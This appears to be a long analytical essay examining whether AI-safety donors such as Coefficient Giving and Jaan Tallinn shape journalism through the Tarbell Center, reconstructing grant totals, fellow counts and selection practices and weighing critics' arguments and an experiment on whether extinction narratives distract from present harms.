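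Most of that history has little to do with the media, but the paper also says that people building AGI use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. In a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres added that some longtermists count our descendants as part of "humanity" even if they are no longer biologically human, so humanity in that sense could avoid "extinction" even if *Homo sapiens* disappeared. A newspaper reader who learns that a donor wants to prevent human extinction will assume that the donor means people like the reader.

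If Torres is right, a journalist could mislead readers by quoting the donors accurately, even without being paid. But the usual warning is about an AI that kills everyone now alive, an outcome that people on both sides of the argument over definitions would want to prevent.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan accepts that the acronym has some use because it points to shared assumptions that outsiders may miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the rationalist community, wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths. Both assume that AI will transform the world and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, although plenty of people fear advanced AI without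 wanting to colonise space.

The grouping also puts Andreessen in the same camp as the people he accuses, so it can't show that one side organised journalists against the other.

Brennan also lists the activities Torres finds sinister, including fundraising, advising people on how to talk to journalists and courting thought leaders, and replies that "All social movements do these things." This is a good answer to the suggestion of a plot but a weaker one to the complaint about money, since few movements have had the $46.1 billion in committed funding that Torres reported in September 2022, shortly before FTX collapsed. Brennan's essay doesn't name Asterisk's own funders, although they are relevant to an argument about donors.

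### The First Monday study

The same special issue of First Monday included *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Princeton's CITP, the centre where they did the research, describes it as an analysis of an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explains that they started with grant recipients of Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. They also looked at 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service that lists jobs at AI companies and in government.

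The study examines four ways in which the community sustains itself:

- Web forums and career advice, which bring in newcomers and direct them to jobs.
- Forecasting, which produces estimates of when powerful AI will arrive and what it will do.
- Safety research, much of which appears online without peer review, so that people can build on one another's work quickly.
- Prize competitions, which reward work on the community's questions.

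The paper mentions media among the projects that the FTX Future Fund supported and notes that existential risk appears regularly in the news, but it does not analyse newsrooms.

Ahmed goes further in interviews. She told Overthink that the community has its own polling organisations, which send the media and policymakers figures on how many people think AI will kill everyone. She said older institutions have always worked the same way. She told Hendrix that the influence on media and policy had been "extraordinarily effective", and that people who thought it was "not that coordinated" should realise it was. She also said she and her colleagues had seen forum members suggest leaving out or playing down a project's ties to effective altruism.

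Hiding a tie is better evidence of coordination than sharing opinions, but Ahmed did not name the projects or say that any of them was a news outlet. She most clearly describes a network that supplies reporters with experts, surveys and ready-made ideas, which they can use without taking money from anyone. Her own research reached the press in that way. She says it partly inspired *Washington Post* reporting on AI-safety groups at universities, very probably the article *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly defence of taking existential risk seriously, calls that article dismissive.

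Ahmed also undercuts part of the accelerationists' case. She told Overthink that the people whom outsiders call doomers, who want to halt AI development until proper safeguards exist, are "not particularly well funded". The Future of Life Institute is an exception, since it called for a pause and had enough money to fund other groups. But her distinction matters because Weiss-Blatt's total includes a great deal of money for people who work inside or alongside AI companies.

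The special issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, collected papers about power that had struggled to find a publisher, and the contributors, unusually, reviewed one another's work. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the computing community. That judgment may well have been unfair, but the contributors probably sympathised with the arguments they were reviewing, which is much the same weakness that critics find in AI-safety research.

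### A strategy for the industry?

Kayser-Bril (2026) focuses on companies rather than donors in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. He writes that tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, talk about far greater harms in the future, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

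Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. Musk and other executives backed the March 2023 call for a pause, but none of them stopped work. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later.

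Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how powerful the story was and used it than that they agreed on this strategy in a secret meeting. He supposes that politicians and journalists found it "more relatable than statistical biases". He therefore attributes the coverage to extinction making a better story, which it would do whether or not anyone funded reporters.

The order of events fits his argument, but companies had other ways to lobby against the Act, and he doesn't show that the warnings changed von der Leyen's mind. He also describes the extinction statement as a letter from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it, and many academics signed it too. By 2026, Meta and people from OpenAI were funding super PACs that attacked "doomers". Talk of extinction may have helped the companies in 2023 and hurt them once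 legislators acted on it, but as a strategy it no longer seems to serve the whole industry.

Other critics blame both enthusiasts and pessimists. The technology writer Molly White, quoted in *Effective obfuscation*, says that effective altruists and accelerationists both assume a super-powerful AI is "just around the corner". In her view, this leaves little room for concerns about algorithmic bias, hidden labour and the rights of artists. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar complaint in *Scientific American* in 2023. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, treats predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two forms of the same hype.

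None of these scholars alleges in these works that safety donors pay journalists, so citing them as evidence of a network of bought reporters misrepresents what they wrote. Gebru and Ahmed say that donors influence which ideas researchers pursue, and Torres says that a rich movement markets itself cleverly. Kayser-Bril, Bender and Hanna mostly criticize companies. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* complains of "Big Tech and its stenographers", meaning people who repeat the industry's claim that its version of the future is inevitable.

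### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Nearly all of these critics make the displacement argument, that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. The journal *Nature* made it in the title of a 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument could be about readers, who may worry less about bias after reading about extinction, or about institutions, which have limited time and money. Ahmed was talking about institutions when she told Hendrix that policymakers who listen to speculative fears have less time for problems that already have testable solutions.

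In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not tone. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

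People who saw the catastrophe headlines rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the February experiment they slightly increased it. The result most favourable to the displacement argument came in May, when people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested, and a larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The June participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

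A blog post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, concludes from this experiment that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That is too strong. The participants saw five headlines once, whereas the public has been reading such headlines for years. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, but a legislative committee has time for only a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, is more cautious. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding and regulators. When Emma Hoes shared the paper online, she wrote without qualification, as its title does, that existential risks do not distract from immediate harms. In the University of Zurich's announcement, she said that discussion of long-term risks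 does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is closer to what the experiments can support.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider how extinction talk affects institutions. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer. The researchers break the displacement argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, a shift in those debates towards the future, and legislation for systems that do not yet exist. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

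They find the argument largely unsupported. The success of ChatGPT explains the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI funding after 2022, to $25.2 billion, more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. That is a good counterexample to the idea that politicians attend only to distant dangers, but it comes from one state, which has since passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risk.

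Swoboda and his co-authors also cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations in the field were still receiving money. This rules out a collapse but not displacement, because interest and funding might have grown faster without the competition. They accept that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data may reduce present harms but do nothing about a system that escapes human control, so a regulator with one budget may have to choose between the two problems.

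## How much safety-donor money has gone to journalism about AI?

The Tarbell Center has received about $26.0 million since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving. These figures come from Trace, a database of public AI-safety grant records compiled by Manifund, a charitable funding platform. Trace lists 17 grants to Tarbell from 11 funders. All but $39,193 of the money came from four of the donors critics name: Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

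The table breaks this total into its known grants. Several of the years come from Civic Tech Field Guide. The last row is a grant to a different outlet, The Argument.

| Donor | Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose or detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Training for Good | Amount updated February 2025 | $999,000 | Tarbell Fellowship, plus Training for Good's running costs |
| Coefficient Giving | Tarbell | November 2024 | $816,000 | Probably one of Trace's five Coefficient grants |
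| Coefficient Giving | Tarbell | August 2025 | $2,888,000 | Probably another of the five |
| Coefficient Giving | Tarbell | Probably after August 2025 | About $18.4 million | Remainder of Trace's Coefficient total |
| Jaan Tallinn | Tarbell | 2024 and 2025 | $1,303,000 | Two grants |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tarbell | September 2026 | $807,000 | General support |
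| EA Infrastructure Fund | Tarbell | 2023 | $593,334 | One grant |
| Future of Life Institute | Tarbell | 2024 | $150,000 | One grant |
| Seven small donors | Tarbell | Various | $39,193 | Tarbell later returned $28,650 |
| Coefficient Giving | The Argument | June 2025 | $1,000,000 | Journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth |

### Why the published totals differ

Trace credits Coefficient Giving with five grants to Tarbell worth $23.1 million. Three of these are probably the first three in the table, which leaves $18.4 million for the other two. The $999,000 grant is the uncertain one, because it went to Training for Good, where the fellowship started. If Trace doesn't count it as Tarbell's, the remainder is $19.4 million across three grants.

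Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* reproduces the donor's description of that grant. Some of the money covered the organisation's general costs rather than journalism. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". A foundation that only wanted better technology reporting would probably not have chosen that category. The category describes the donor's reason for paying, but it is not evidence of what any fellow went on to write.

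The three grants total $4.703 million, which is probably the source of the $4.7 million figure attributed to Fox News. Fox covered the subject in August 2026 in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026). The figure is correct for those three grants but about $18 million too low as a total for Coefficient Giving's support of Tarbell.

Tarbell's own figure falls between the two. In a job advertisement with a March 2026 deadline, the Tarbell Center said it had raised about $20 million since 2023. The grants that can be dated to August 2025 or earlier total less than $7 million, so about $13 million must have arrived or been promised in the following months. About $5 million more from Coefficient Giving would then have come after the advertisement, followed by Tallinn's $807,000 in September. This reconstruction depends on a rounded number, and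 Tarbell may not count multi-year commitments the way Trace does. Trace's earlier start date, 2022, can't explain the $6 million gap, because Tarbell was small then.

If the reconstruction is right, most of the $26 million came too late to have paid for the coverage that started the dispute. NBC News published its story about OpenAI's subpoenas in October 2025, and the Washington Examiner reviewed the fellows' work that November. Tarbell's budget for all of 2025 was $4 million, so the $26 million includes a lot of money it had not yet spent when the news of 2023 to 2025 was published.

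Trace is also incomplete. Civic Tech Field Guide names seven Tarbell funders that Trace omits, including Scott Alexander's ACX Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. The guide gives no amounts. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Tarbell discloses donors who give more than $10,000, so if the guide copied Tarbell's list, each of the seven probably gave at least that much. Adding them is unlikely to change the total much, but $26.0 million is best treated as a minimum for what donors have committed.

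The records also conflict on Tallinn's grants. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million, but Tallinn's two earlier grants in Trace total $1.3 million. Tarbell may not have received the second grant by then, or its published range may have covered only one grant. The Examiner gave the same range for the Future of Life Institute, whose $150,000 gift fits within it. That gift, which caused the row at NBC, is less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded income.

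### Dependence on one donor

The Tarbell Center has tried to find money elsewhere, with little success. In September 2025 it was asking for donations on Manifund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match gifts from the public up to $200,000. The Manifund page raised $28,650 from six people. One of them, Marcus Abramovitch, gave $7,500 but complained that charities in the movement should not try so hard to raise money from anyone other than Open Philanthropy. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, recommended $10,000 as a "regrantor", someone who decides where to send other people's money, so fewer than six of the backers were independent.

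Tarbell returned all $28,650 in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who once ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm and pleaded guilty to fraud after FTX collapsed. Trace still includes the gifts, but subtracting them lowers the total only slightly, to $25,964,807. The decision is relevant to Tarbell's relations with Bankman-Fried's circle because David Sacks had named Bankman-Fried as a backer of the wider network, and Tarbell now refuses money from a platform that employs one of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues.

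Coefficient Giving's 89% share matters more than the number of funders. If it stopped giving, the other donors' recorded gifts since 2022, about $2.9 million in total, would not cover one year at Tarbell's 2025 budget. Coefficient Giving therefore has a great deal of potential power over Tarbell.

The Manifund appeal also described the purpose of the money more explicitly than phrases like "general support" do. Tarbell told prospective donors that newsrooms were short of money and staff. It also listed as a problem journalists' scepticism that AI could transform society within 20 years or pose large-scale risks, and said it wanted every major newsroom to have a team with a deep understanding of such risks. Donors who responded were paying both for more reporting and for reporters who would take those possibilities seriously.

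### What Tarbell passes on

Not all of the money given to Tarbell goes to newsrooms. Tarbell also employs about a dozen people, trains its fellows for three months and publishes *Transformer*. In 2025 it planned to give out $350,000 to $400,000 in reporting grants, at most a tenth of its budget. The fellowship is much larger. According to a later Tarbell Center job advertisement, the programme's director would control more than $3.5 million and be expected to expand it from 15 fellows a year to more than 30. With 30 fellows, $3.5 million is a little under $120,000 each, which has to cover training and staff as well as salaries.

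Tarbell pledged in October 2026 to give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027 under its newest programme. The first two grants, $480,000 for "Machine Gods" and $250,000 for NPR, make up about 7% of the pledge. According to Tani, NPR's money will help its "Power and Influence" desk expand coverage of how AI intersects with politics, money and power. Roush reports that applications for the current round are open until 11 December, so most recipients are still unknown.

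Adding the $10 million to the $26 million could count the same money twice, because donors pay Tarbell and Tarbell pays newsrooms. Tarbell may also need to raise more to keep its promise, since it said in its advertisement for a grants director that it would look for extra money whenever it found enough good projects.

The pledge is much bigger than Tarbell's earlier plans. In September 2025, Tarbell wanted to test newsroom grants with $500,000 in the following year. By early 2026, it was offering the new director a budget of at least $2 million a year, which might pass $10 million a year by 2030. The pledge of $10 million over the 15 months from October 2026 is about $8 million a year, close to what Tarbell had hoped to reach by 2030.

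The job advertisement also gave examples of grants Tarbell might make, including $400,000 for the *Washington Post* to investigate lobbying by AI companies and $400,000 for Fox News to set up a section on advanced AI and the companies building it. These were illustrations, and the outlets may not have known about them. Five months later, Fox published Briceno's article about newsrooms that take Tarbell's money.

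Abu-Fadel, in an article drafted with AI from Tani's report, says that Tarbell had committed about $400,000 in the four years before the pledge. This can't be everything Tarbell spent on journalists, because the 2025 fellowship class alone would have cost more. It roughly equals one year of reporting grants, so it probably refers to part of that programme. The new fund is about 25 times that figure, but only about 2.5 times Tarbell's $4 million budget for 2025.

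The $23.1 million Tarbell total presumably already includes Coefficient Giving's support for *Transformer*, so listing *Transformer* as a separate recipient would count that money twice. In 2025, Tarbell planned to give *Transformer* a team of five and raise its readership from 6,000 subscribers to more than 40,000.

### Are there 80 funded journalists?

The New York Post claimed that effective altruism had placed more than 80 journalists in leading newsrooms, which is higher than Tarbell's count. In September 2025, Tarbell told donors that it had supported more than 50 journalists, and it had reason to give the highest accurate number because it was seeking donations. It listed 25 fellowship placements, over 25 projects with reporting grants, and three senior writers on residencies. The advertisements of early 2026 still gave the figure as "50+".

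Only the 25 fellows fit the Post's description of journalists embedded in newsrooms. Freelancers who get a few thousand dollars for one article don't join a newsroom's staff. Tarbell's examples of such projects include an investigation of the weapons company Anduril for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico, and a series on AI's energy use in *MIT Technology Review*. Residents aren't placed in newsrooms either. One of the three, former *New York Times* correspondent Nathaniel Popper, spent six months on research before Bloomberg hired him as an editor.

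Adding the class of 2026 would bring the Tarbell count to about 70, closer to 80. Tarbell had planned for 20 fellows that year, though the later advertisement gives the programme's current size as 15. But on Tarbell's usual timetable, those fellows would not have entered their newsrooms until September, four months after the Post published its figure. The number working in newsrooms at any one time is lower still, because placements last nine months unless extended. By September 2025, 42% of the alumni who had been full-time fellows had gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets.

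Bentham's Bulldog, a supporter of effective altruism, concedes in a furious reply, *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, that whether there are 80 such journalists "depends a bit on how you count". That is fair, but the evidence better supports a count of 25 by late 2025 and around 40 a year later for reporters whom safety donors have paid to work in newsrooms through Tarbell.

The number will probably rise quickly if the fellowship doubles as planned. The Tarbell Center's fellowship page now lists CNBC, CBS News, *USA Today*, *Fortune*, *Scientific American* and NPR among its partners. The center hopes to have supported 10,000 stories by 2030. The Post's number may therefore become accurate within a few years, even for Tarbell fellows alone.

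### Other outlets

Coefficient Giving's $1 million grant to The Argument is the largest in the table to an outlet outside Tarbell. Its stated purpose was something other than AI, so it counts as media funding, but it is doubtful whether it counts as funding for AI coverage. The Washington Examiner pointed out that The Argument later ran a piece arguing that people must be able to sue AI companies and a favourable review of a book predicting that those companies could destroy humanity. The grant is relevant because money for general running costs can free a publication to cover anything, but it would be wrong to count the full $1 million as payment for those two articles.

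Future Perfect, a section of the American news site Vox, takes much of its inspiration from effective altruism. It began in 2018 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, which is not a safety donor. In articles about Anthropic, Future Perfect has disclosed support from the BEMC Foundation, whose main funder, James McClave, was an early investor in the company. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's family foundation awarded Future Perfect a grant for a reporting project, which Vox paused after FTX collapsed. Future Perfect therefore has financial ties to people in this story, but mainly through different donors from those who fund Tarbell.

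Open Philanthropy has supported *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ozy Brennan's reply to Émile Torres. *Asterisk* grew out of the effective altruist community and is aimed at readers interested in that community's ideas. It covers subjects from public health to AI, so only part of any grant to it could count as money for AI journalism.

### A small part of a billion dollars

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's total for the whole field had passed $1 billion by November 2025. Tarbell's $26.0 million is 2.6% of $1 billion, or 2.7% with The Argument included. Grants to other outlets, such as Future Perfect and *Asterisk*, would raise the share, but it would take another $23 million to reach 5%. On these figures, only a few percent of the billion dollars that Sacks called "propaganda money" went to journalism.

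The comparison is rough and favours the critics, because much of Tarbell's money apparently arrived after Weiss-Blatt had published her total. Counting only the grants that can be dated to August 2025 or earlier lowers Tarbell's share to about 0.7%. Both figures cover only journalism and exclude other efforts to persuade the public, such as advocacy campaigns and payments to video creators.

Journalism's share of Coefficient Giving's recent spending is higher. Journalism received about a tenth of the $205 million the donor has put into work on transformative AI since January 2024, if that total includes all the money for Tarbell.

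The amounts are also large for journalism. At Tarbell's top ordinary salary of $120,000, $10 million would pay more than 80 reporters for a year, and few newsrooms have more than a handful of people covering AI. Some sympathetic donors have wondered whether the extra money is necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and reviews charities for people worried about its risks, praised Tarbell in November 2025 but was unsure that the area needed more investment, because he never had trouble finding technology reporting to read.

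### Stakes in Anthropic

Briceno describes Tarbell as a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor, and two of its main sources of money fit that description. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Tallinn also joined the second round, led by Bankman-Fried, which raised $580 million in April 2022. The two rounds total $704 million, which Timnit Gebru attributed to 2021.

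Tallinn invests through Metaplanet, his holding company. Moskovitz reportedly moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to reduce the appearance of a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value has multiplied since then. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and used to run Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

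If a nonprofit now owns Moskovitz's shares, he can't simply keep the profit when they rise. That removes much of the personal motive but leaves some of the institutional one, because the causes he supports would have more to spend if Anthropic did well. Tallinn gives away a great deal of money, but because his shares are in a holding company, he still has an ordinary investor's interest in their price.

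Critics are right that these donors have something to gain, and the size of the gifts doesn't rule out a financial motive. Coefficient Giving's total grants to Tarbell equal less than 5% of a $500 million stake in Anthropic, so if favourable coverage raised the company's value by 5%, the stake would gain more than the grants cost.

But profit seems unlikely to have been the original motive. Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI safety in 2015, six years before Anthropic first raised money, and Tallinn had helped found the Future of Life Institute by then. They seem to have invested in Anthropic because they already worried about AI, as Gebru also assumes. The investment could still affect which risks they now take most seriously, or how they judge Anthropic compared with its rivals.

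Tarbell's priorities are also an odd way to protect the shares. The first item on its list for newsroom grants is accountability reporting on the leading AI companies, naming Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The reporting would cover whether they are keeping their safety commitments and what happens when they harm users. An investor who wanted only a higher share price would be taking a risk by funding this, though he might accept the risk if he expected reporters to find worse things at OpenAI.

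The New York Post included Omidyar Network's Reporters in Residence in its count of 80. Omidyar Network is not a safety donor in the sense used here, because its technology work is mostly about corporate power and effects on society today, and it is not among Tarbell's recorded funders. It has invested in Anthropic, as Moskovitz and Tallinn have, so it has a similar conflict of interest when it pays for AI reporting. But its funding of reporters is not part of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's giving.

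## Do donors shape what funded journalists write?

Donors who own shares in an AI company have a reason to care how reporters cover it, but they would need a way to affect the coverage. They could tell reporters what to write, pick reporters who already agree with them, pick the subjects, or leave reporters hoping for more money and reluctant to offend. There is good evidence that Tarbell uses its donors' money to select people and subjects, most of it from Tarbell's own advertisements. No one has publicly produced an instruction to a reporter. It is still unknown whether the funding changed the stories, because nobody has published the comparison that would show it.

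### Instructions to reporters

Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that fellows and their host newsrooms have "total autonomy" behind its firewall, and he told the Washington Examiner much the same. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving told Tani that the donor has "no involvement in coverage decisions" and "every reason to believe" Tarbell and the newsrooms keep to standards that produce fair journalism. Bajekal is in a position to know what Coefficient Giving itself does, but her statement about Tarbell and the newsrooms only expresses trust, because a donor that stays out of newsrooms can't vouch for what happens in them.

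The newsrooms' account is consistent with this. Tani reports that The Verge treats its fellows largely as junior employees. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell dismissed OpenAI's complaint to NBC as "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

All of these people would probably say the same things even if the firewall did not work. If they admitted that Tarbell gave newsrooms orders, Tarbell would lose its partners and the newsrooms would lose their readers' trust. Tani also asked a leading thinker on media ethics in nonprofits, who declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved. That was honest, but it left the newsrooms' account without an independent check.

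No instruction to a fellow has surfaced despite many opportunities, which is better evidence for the firewall. Around 40 fellows have worked in competing newsrooms, with editors who would gladly publish a story about a funder trying to dictate coverage. Tani, whose own outlet briefly had a fellow, wrote a sceptical article about Tarbell and still reported that fellows have "complete editorial independence". Even The Dossier, which calls Tarbell an influence operation, concedes that there is no public memo giving orders to Tarbell's reporters. A suggestion made in a mentoring call would leave no memo, so this doesn't rule out occasional attempts to influence coverage. But regularly instructing dozens of journalists would be hard to hide from their colleagues.

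Tarbell did once plan to work on articles itself. In an application for 2024 funding, it proposed a six-month pilot called Tarbell Voices for 10 to 20 people, ranging from new journalists to full-time AI governance experts. Each would write a monthly article on AI with Tarbell's team, which would edit it and help place it in a major outlet. The pilot would have cost $32,000.

Tarbell could not have run this scheme under the firewall it now describes, because an organisation that edits an article can change its angle. Tarbell's 2025 lists of programmes don't include Tarbell Voices, and it is unclear whether the pilot ever ran. The fellowship was a separate programme in which newsrooms did the editing. The plan is therefore weak evidence about the fellows, but it suggests that Tarbell did not always think it should stay out of the writing.

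### Who becomes a fellow

A firewall applies only once a fellow is in the newsroom, and by then Tarbell has rejected nearly everyone who applied. In 2023, it chose its first five fellows from more than 950 candidates. In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (2025), Tarbell's operations director, Sawyer Bernath, advertised for someone to help vet more than 2,000 applications. Tarbell was then planning a class of 20, so about one applicant in a hundred would get in.

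Tarbell receives so many applications that it has great freedom to choose fellows by their outlook. If only a tenth of 2,000 applicants were seriously worried about human extinction, those 200 people could still fill the class ten times over. Tarbell could probably admit only worried applicants, or none of them, without accepting weak journalists. The number of applicants doesn't show whether it does either.

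The Tarbell Center's advertisements give some idea of whether donors shape what funded journalists write. In the call for its 2025 class, the center asked for people concerned about AI's risks. It treated experience in AI governance or technical research as an advantage equal to experience in journalism, and required neither. It also said that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards". In its call a year later, the center no longer asked for concerned applicants or mentioned safety standards, but it still mentioned policy proposals.

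Promoting policy proposals is closer to advocacy than to reporting. Both calls appeared on a forum for effective altruists, who would expect a career to be justified by its effect on the world. Tarbell may have described the job differently to working journalists. But someone who applied because of that line would probably have joined a newsroom with some policies in mind.

Little is known about the fellows' views. Tarbell described the work of four fellows in its first class. One expected to cover global development for *Time*, and another nuclear policy and national security for Semafor. A third was writing for the *New Yorker* about violence between intimate partners. Only the fourth planned to cover the risks of AI. The programme was not yet restricted to AI, so these four are weak evidence about later classes. But effective altruists favour three of the four subjects, as one would expect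 if Tarbell recruited largely from within the movement.

Lynette Bye, a fellow from the following year, writes in *AI Journalist*, a page on her website, that she was one of eight fellows chosen from more than 500 candidates. She tells readers that she comes to the subject believing that AI is "a big deal" and that it is important for it to go well. Many accelerationists could agree with both beliefs. AI-ethics scholars such as Emily Bender are the most likely to object, because they would call the first one hype.

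The people running the programme have backgrounds in existential-risk work and journalism. According to the Tarbell Center, Bernath used to direct the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academics, and the partnerships director, Leah Harrison, spent more than two decades at Bloomberg. Newsrooms interview the candidates, and an editor is likely to reject someone who sounds like a campaigner.

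Fellows then take a course, which could influence them as much as selection does. In 2024 it took about ten hours a week for three months and covered the technical and governance fundamentals of AI, with lectures from experts. It has since become full-time. The course's designers have to decide how to divide the time between topics such as systems that escape human control and biased hiring software, so the syllabus would be more useful evidence than statements about the firewall.

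Bernath's post says that whoever runs the fellowship will build a community of journalists who "shape how the world understands transformative AI". He also writes, in a personal capacity, that Tarbell is not an advocacy group and often funds reporting it disagrees with. Both can be true if Tarbell wants reporters to take powerful AI seriously and doesn't mind what they conclude about it. But the critics also dispute whether powerful AI deserves to be taken so seriously.

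Marius Hobbhahn, an AI-safety researcher and Tarbell donor, thinks its training makes for better reporting. Several fellows had interviewed him, and he wrote on Tarbell's fundraising page that they had read the paper in question, made fewer factual errors than most journalists and asked critical questions. He added that he did not mean they shared his opinions. Hobbhahn is not a neutral judge, since he agreed with the programme's aims and recommended $10,000 for it. His case also shows how small the field is, since he was both a source for the reporters and a backer of the organisation that paid them.

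### Which subjects get money

Tarbell's reporting grants steer journalists more openly, because each round comes with a list of subjects. The June 2026 round offered $1,000 to $20,000 for original reporting in six areas, according to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*:

- Accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models
- AI policy and politics
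- Explainers and analysis
- AI in governments and militaries
- Effects on labour
- AI developments in China

Extinction is not on the list, though it could fit under several of the headings, most obviously the first, on companies' safety practices. The previous round had the same six areas, and Creative Writing News' *The Tarbell AI Reporting Grants* gives some of the angles Tarbell suggested for that round, including how companies test their models for safety, how AI affects particular professions and the environment, and how far public beliefs about AI differ from what the technology can do. A reporter could use the last of these to show that people fear AI too much.

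The list leans towards scrutiny. AI's benefits have no heading, so a reporter writing about a drug discovered with AI would have to present the story as an explainer. The judging criteria are more balanced. Judges consider whether a story would help the public understand AI's "risks, opportunities, and societal implications", whether it would reach a large audience, and whether the applicant has the experience and a realistic budget to complete it.

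The grant areas have changed somewhat. Talking Biz News described an earlier round, when the largest grant was $15,000, that also sought analysis of trends that might show how AI will "reshape society (or not)". That area, the most speculative of the set, has since been dropped, and labour and China have been added. Donors pressing for more stories about a distant catastrophe would be expected to change the list in the opposite direction.

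Tarbell describes its purpose differently depending on whom it is asking for money. On Manifund, where many donors work on AI safety, it said it wanted journalists to treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change. It cited risks such as bioterrorism, loss of control over AI systems and mass unemployment. It also said expert reporters would recognise "warning shots", incidents that give early evidence of worse dangers, and convey their urgency to decision-makers. On a page for the general public, Tarbell began its list of risks with deepfake nudes, biased algorithms and scams, and ended it with human extinction.

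Both descriptions are true, because Tarbell pays for reporting on all of these things. But the difference suggests Tarbell knows its core supporters care most about catastrophe and expects other readers to care more about other issues.

A grant can't force a story on an unwilling editor, since successful applicants may need a letter of interest from an editor before they receive any money. But editors would like to run many stories, and grants can determine which of them a freelancer can afford to report. The Dossier calculates from Tarbell's public figures that Tarbell pays an average of more than $7,600 per article. At that rate, its 2025 grant budget would have paid for about 50 articles. The Dossier also says that Tarbell's staff make the final decision when the judges disagree about an application, and calls this "editorial power" exercised before anyone has written a word. That is a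 fair description of a selection effect, but it applies to every grant programme that can't fund all its applicants.

The ordinary rules of nonprofit journalism allow a funder to pay a newsroom to cover AI, or even AI safety, as long as the funder leaves individual stories alone. The *Editorial Independence Policy* of Mountain State Spotlight, a West Virginia newsroom, follows standards set by the Institute for Nonprofit News, a trade association. These standards require a firewall between coverage decisions and all sources of revenue, but allow newsrooms to consider donations to support coverage of particular topics. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* adopts the same standards, which give donors no right to review or influence content.

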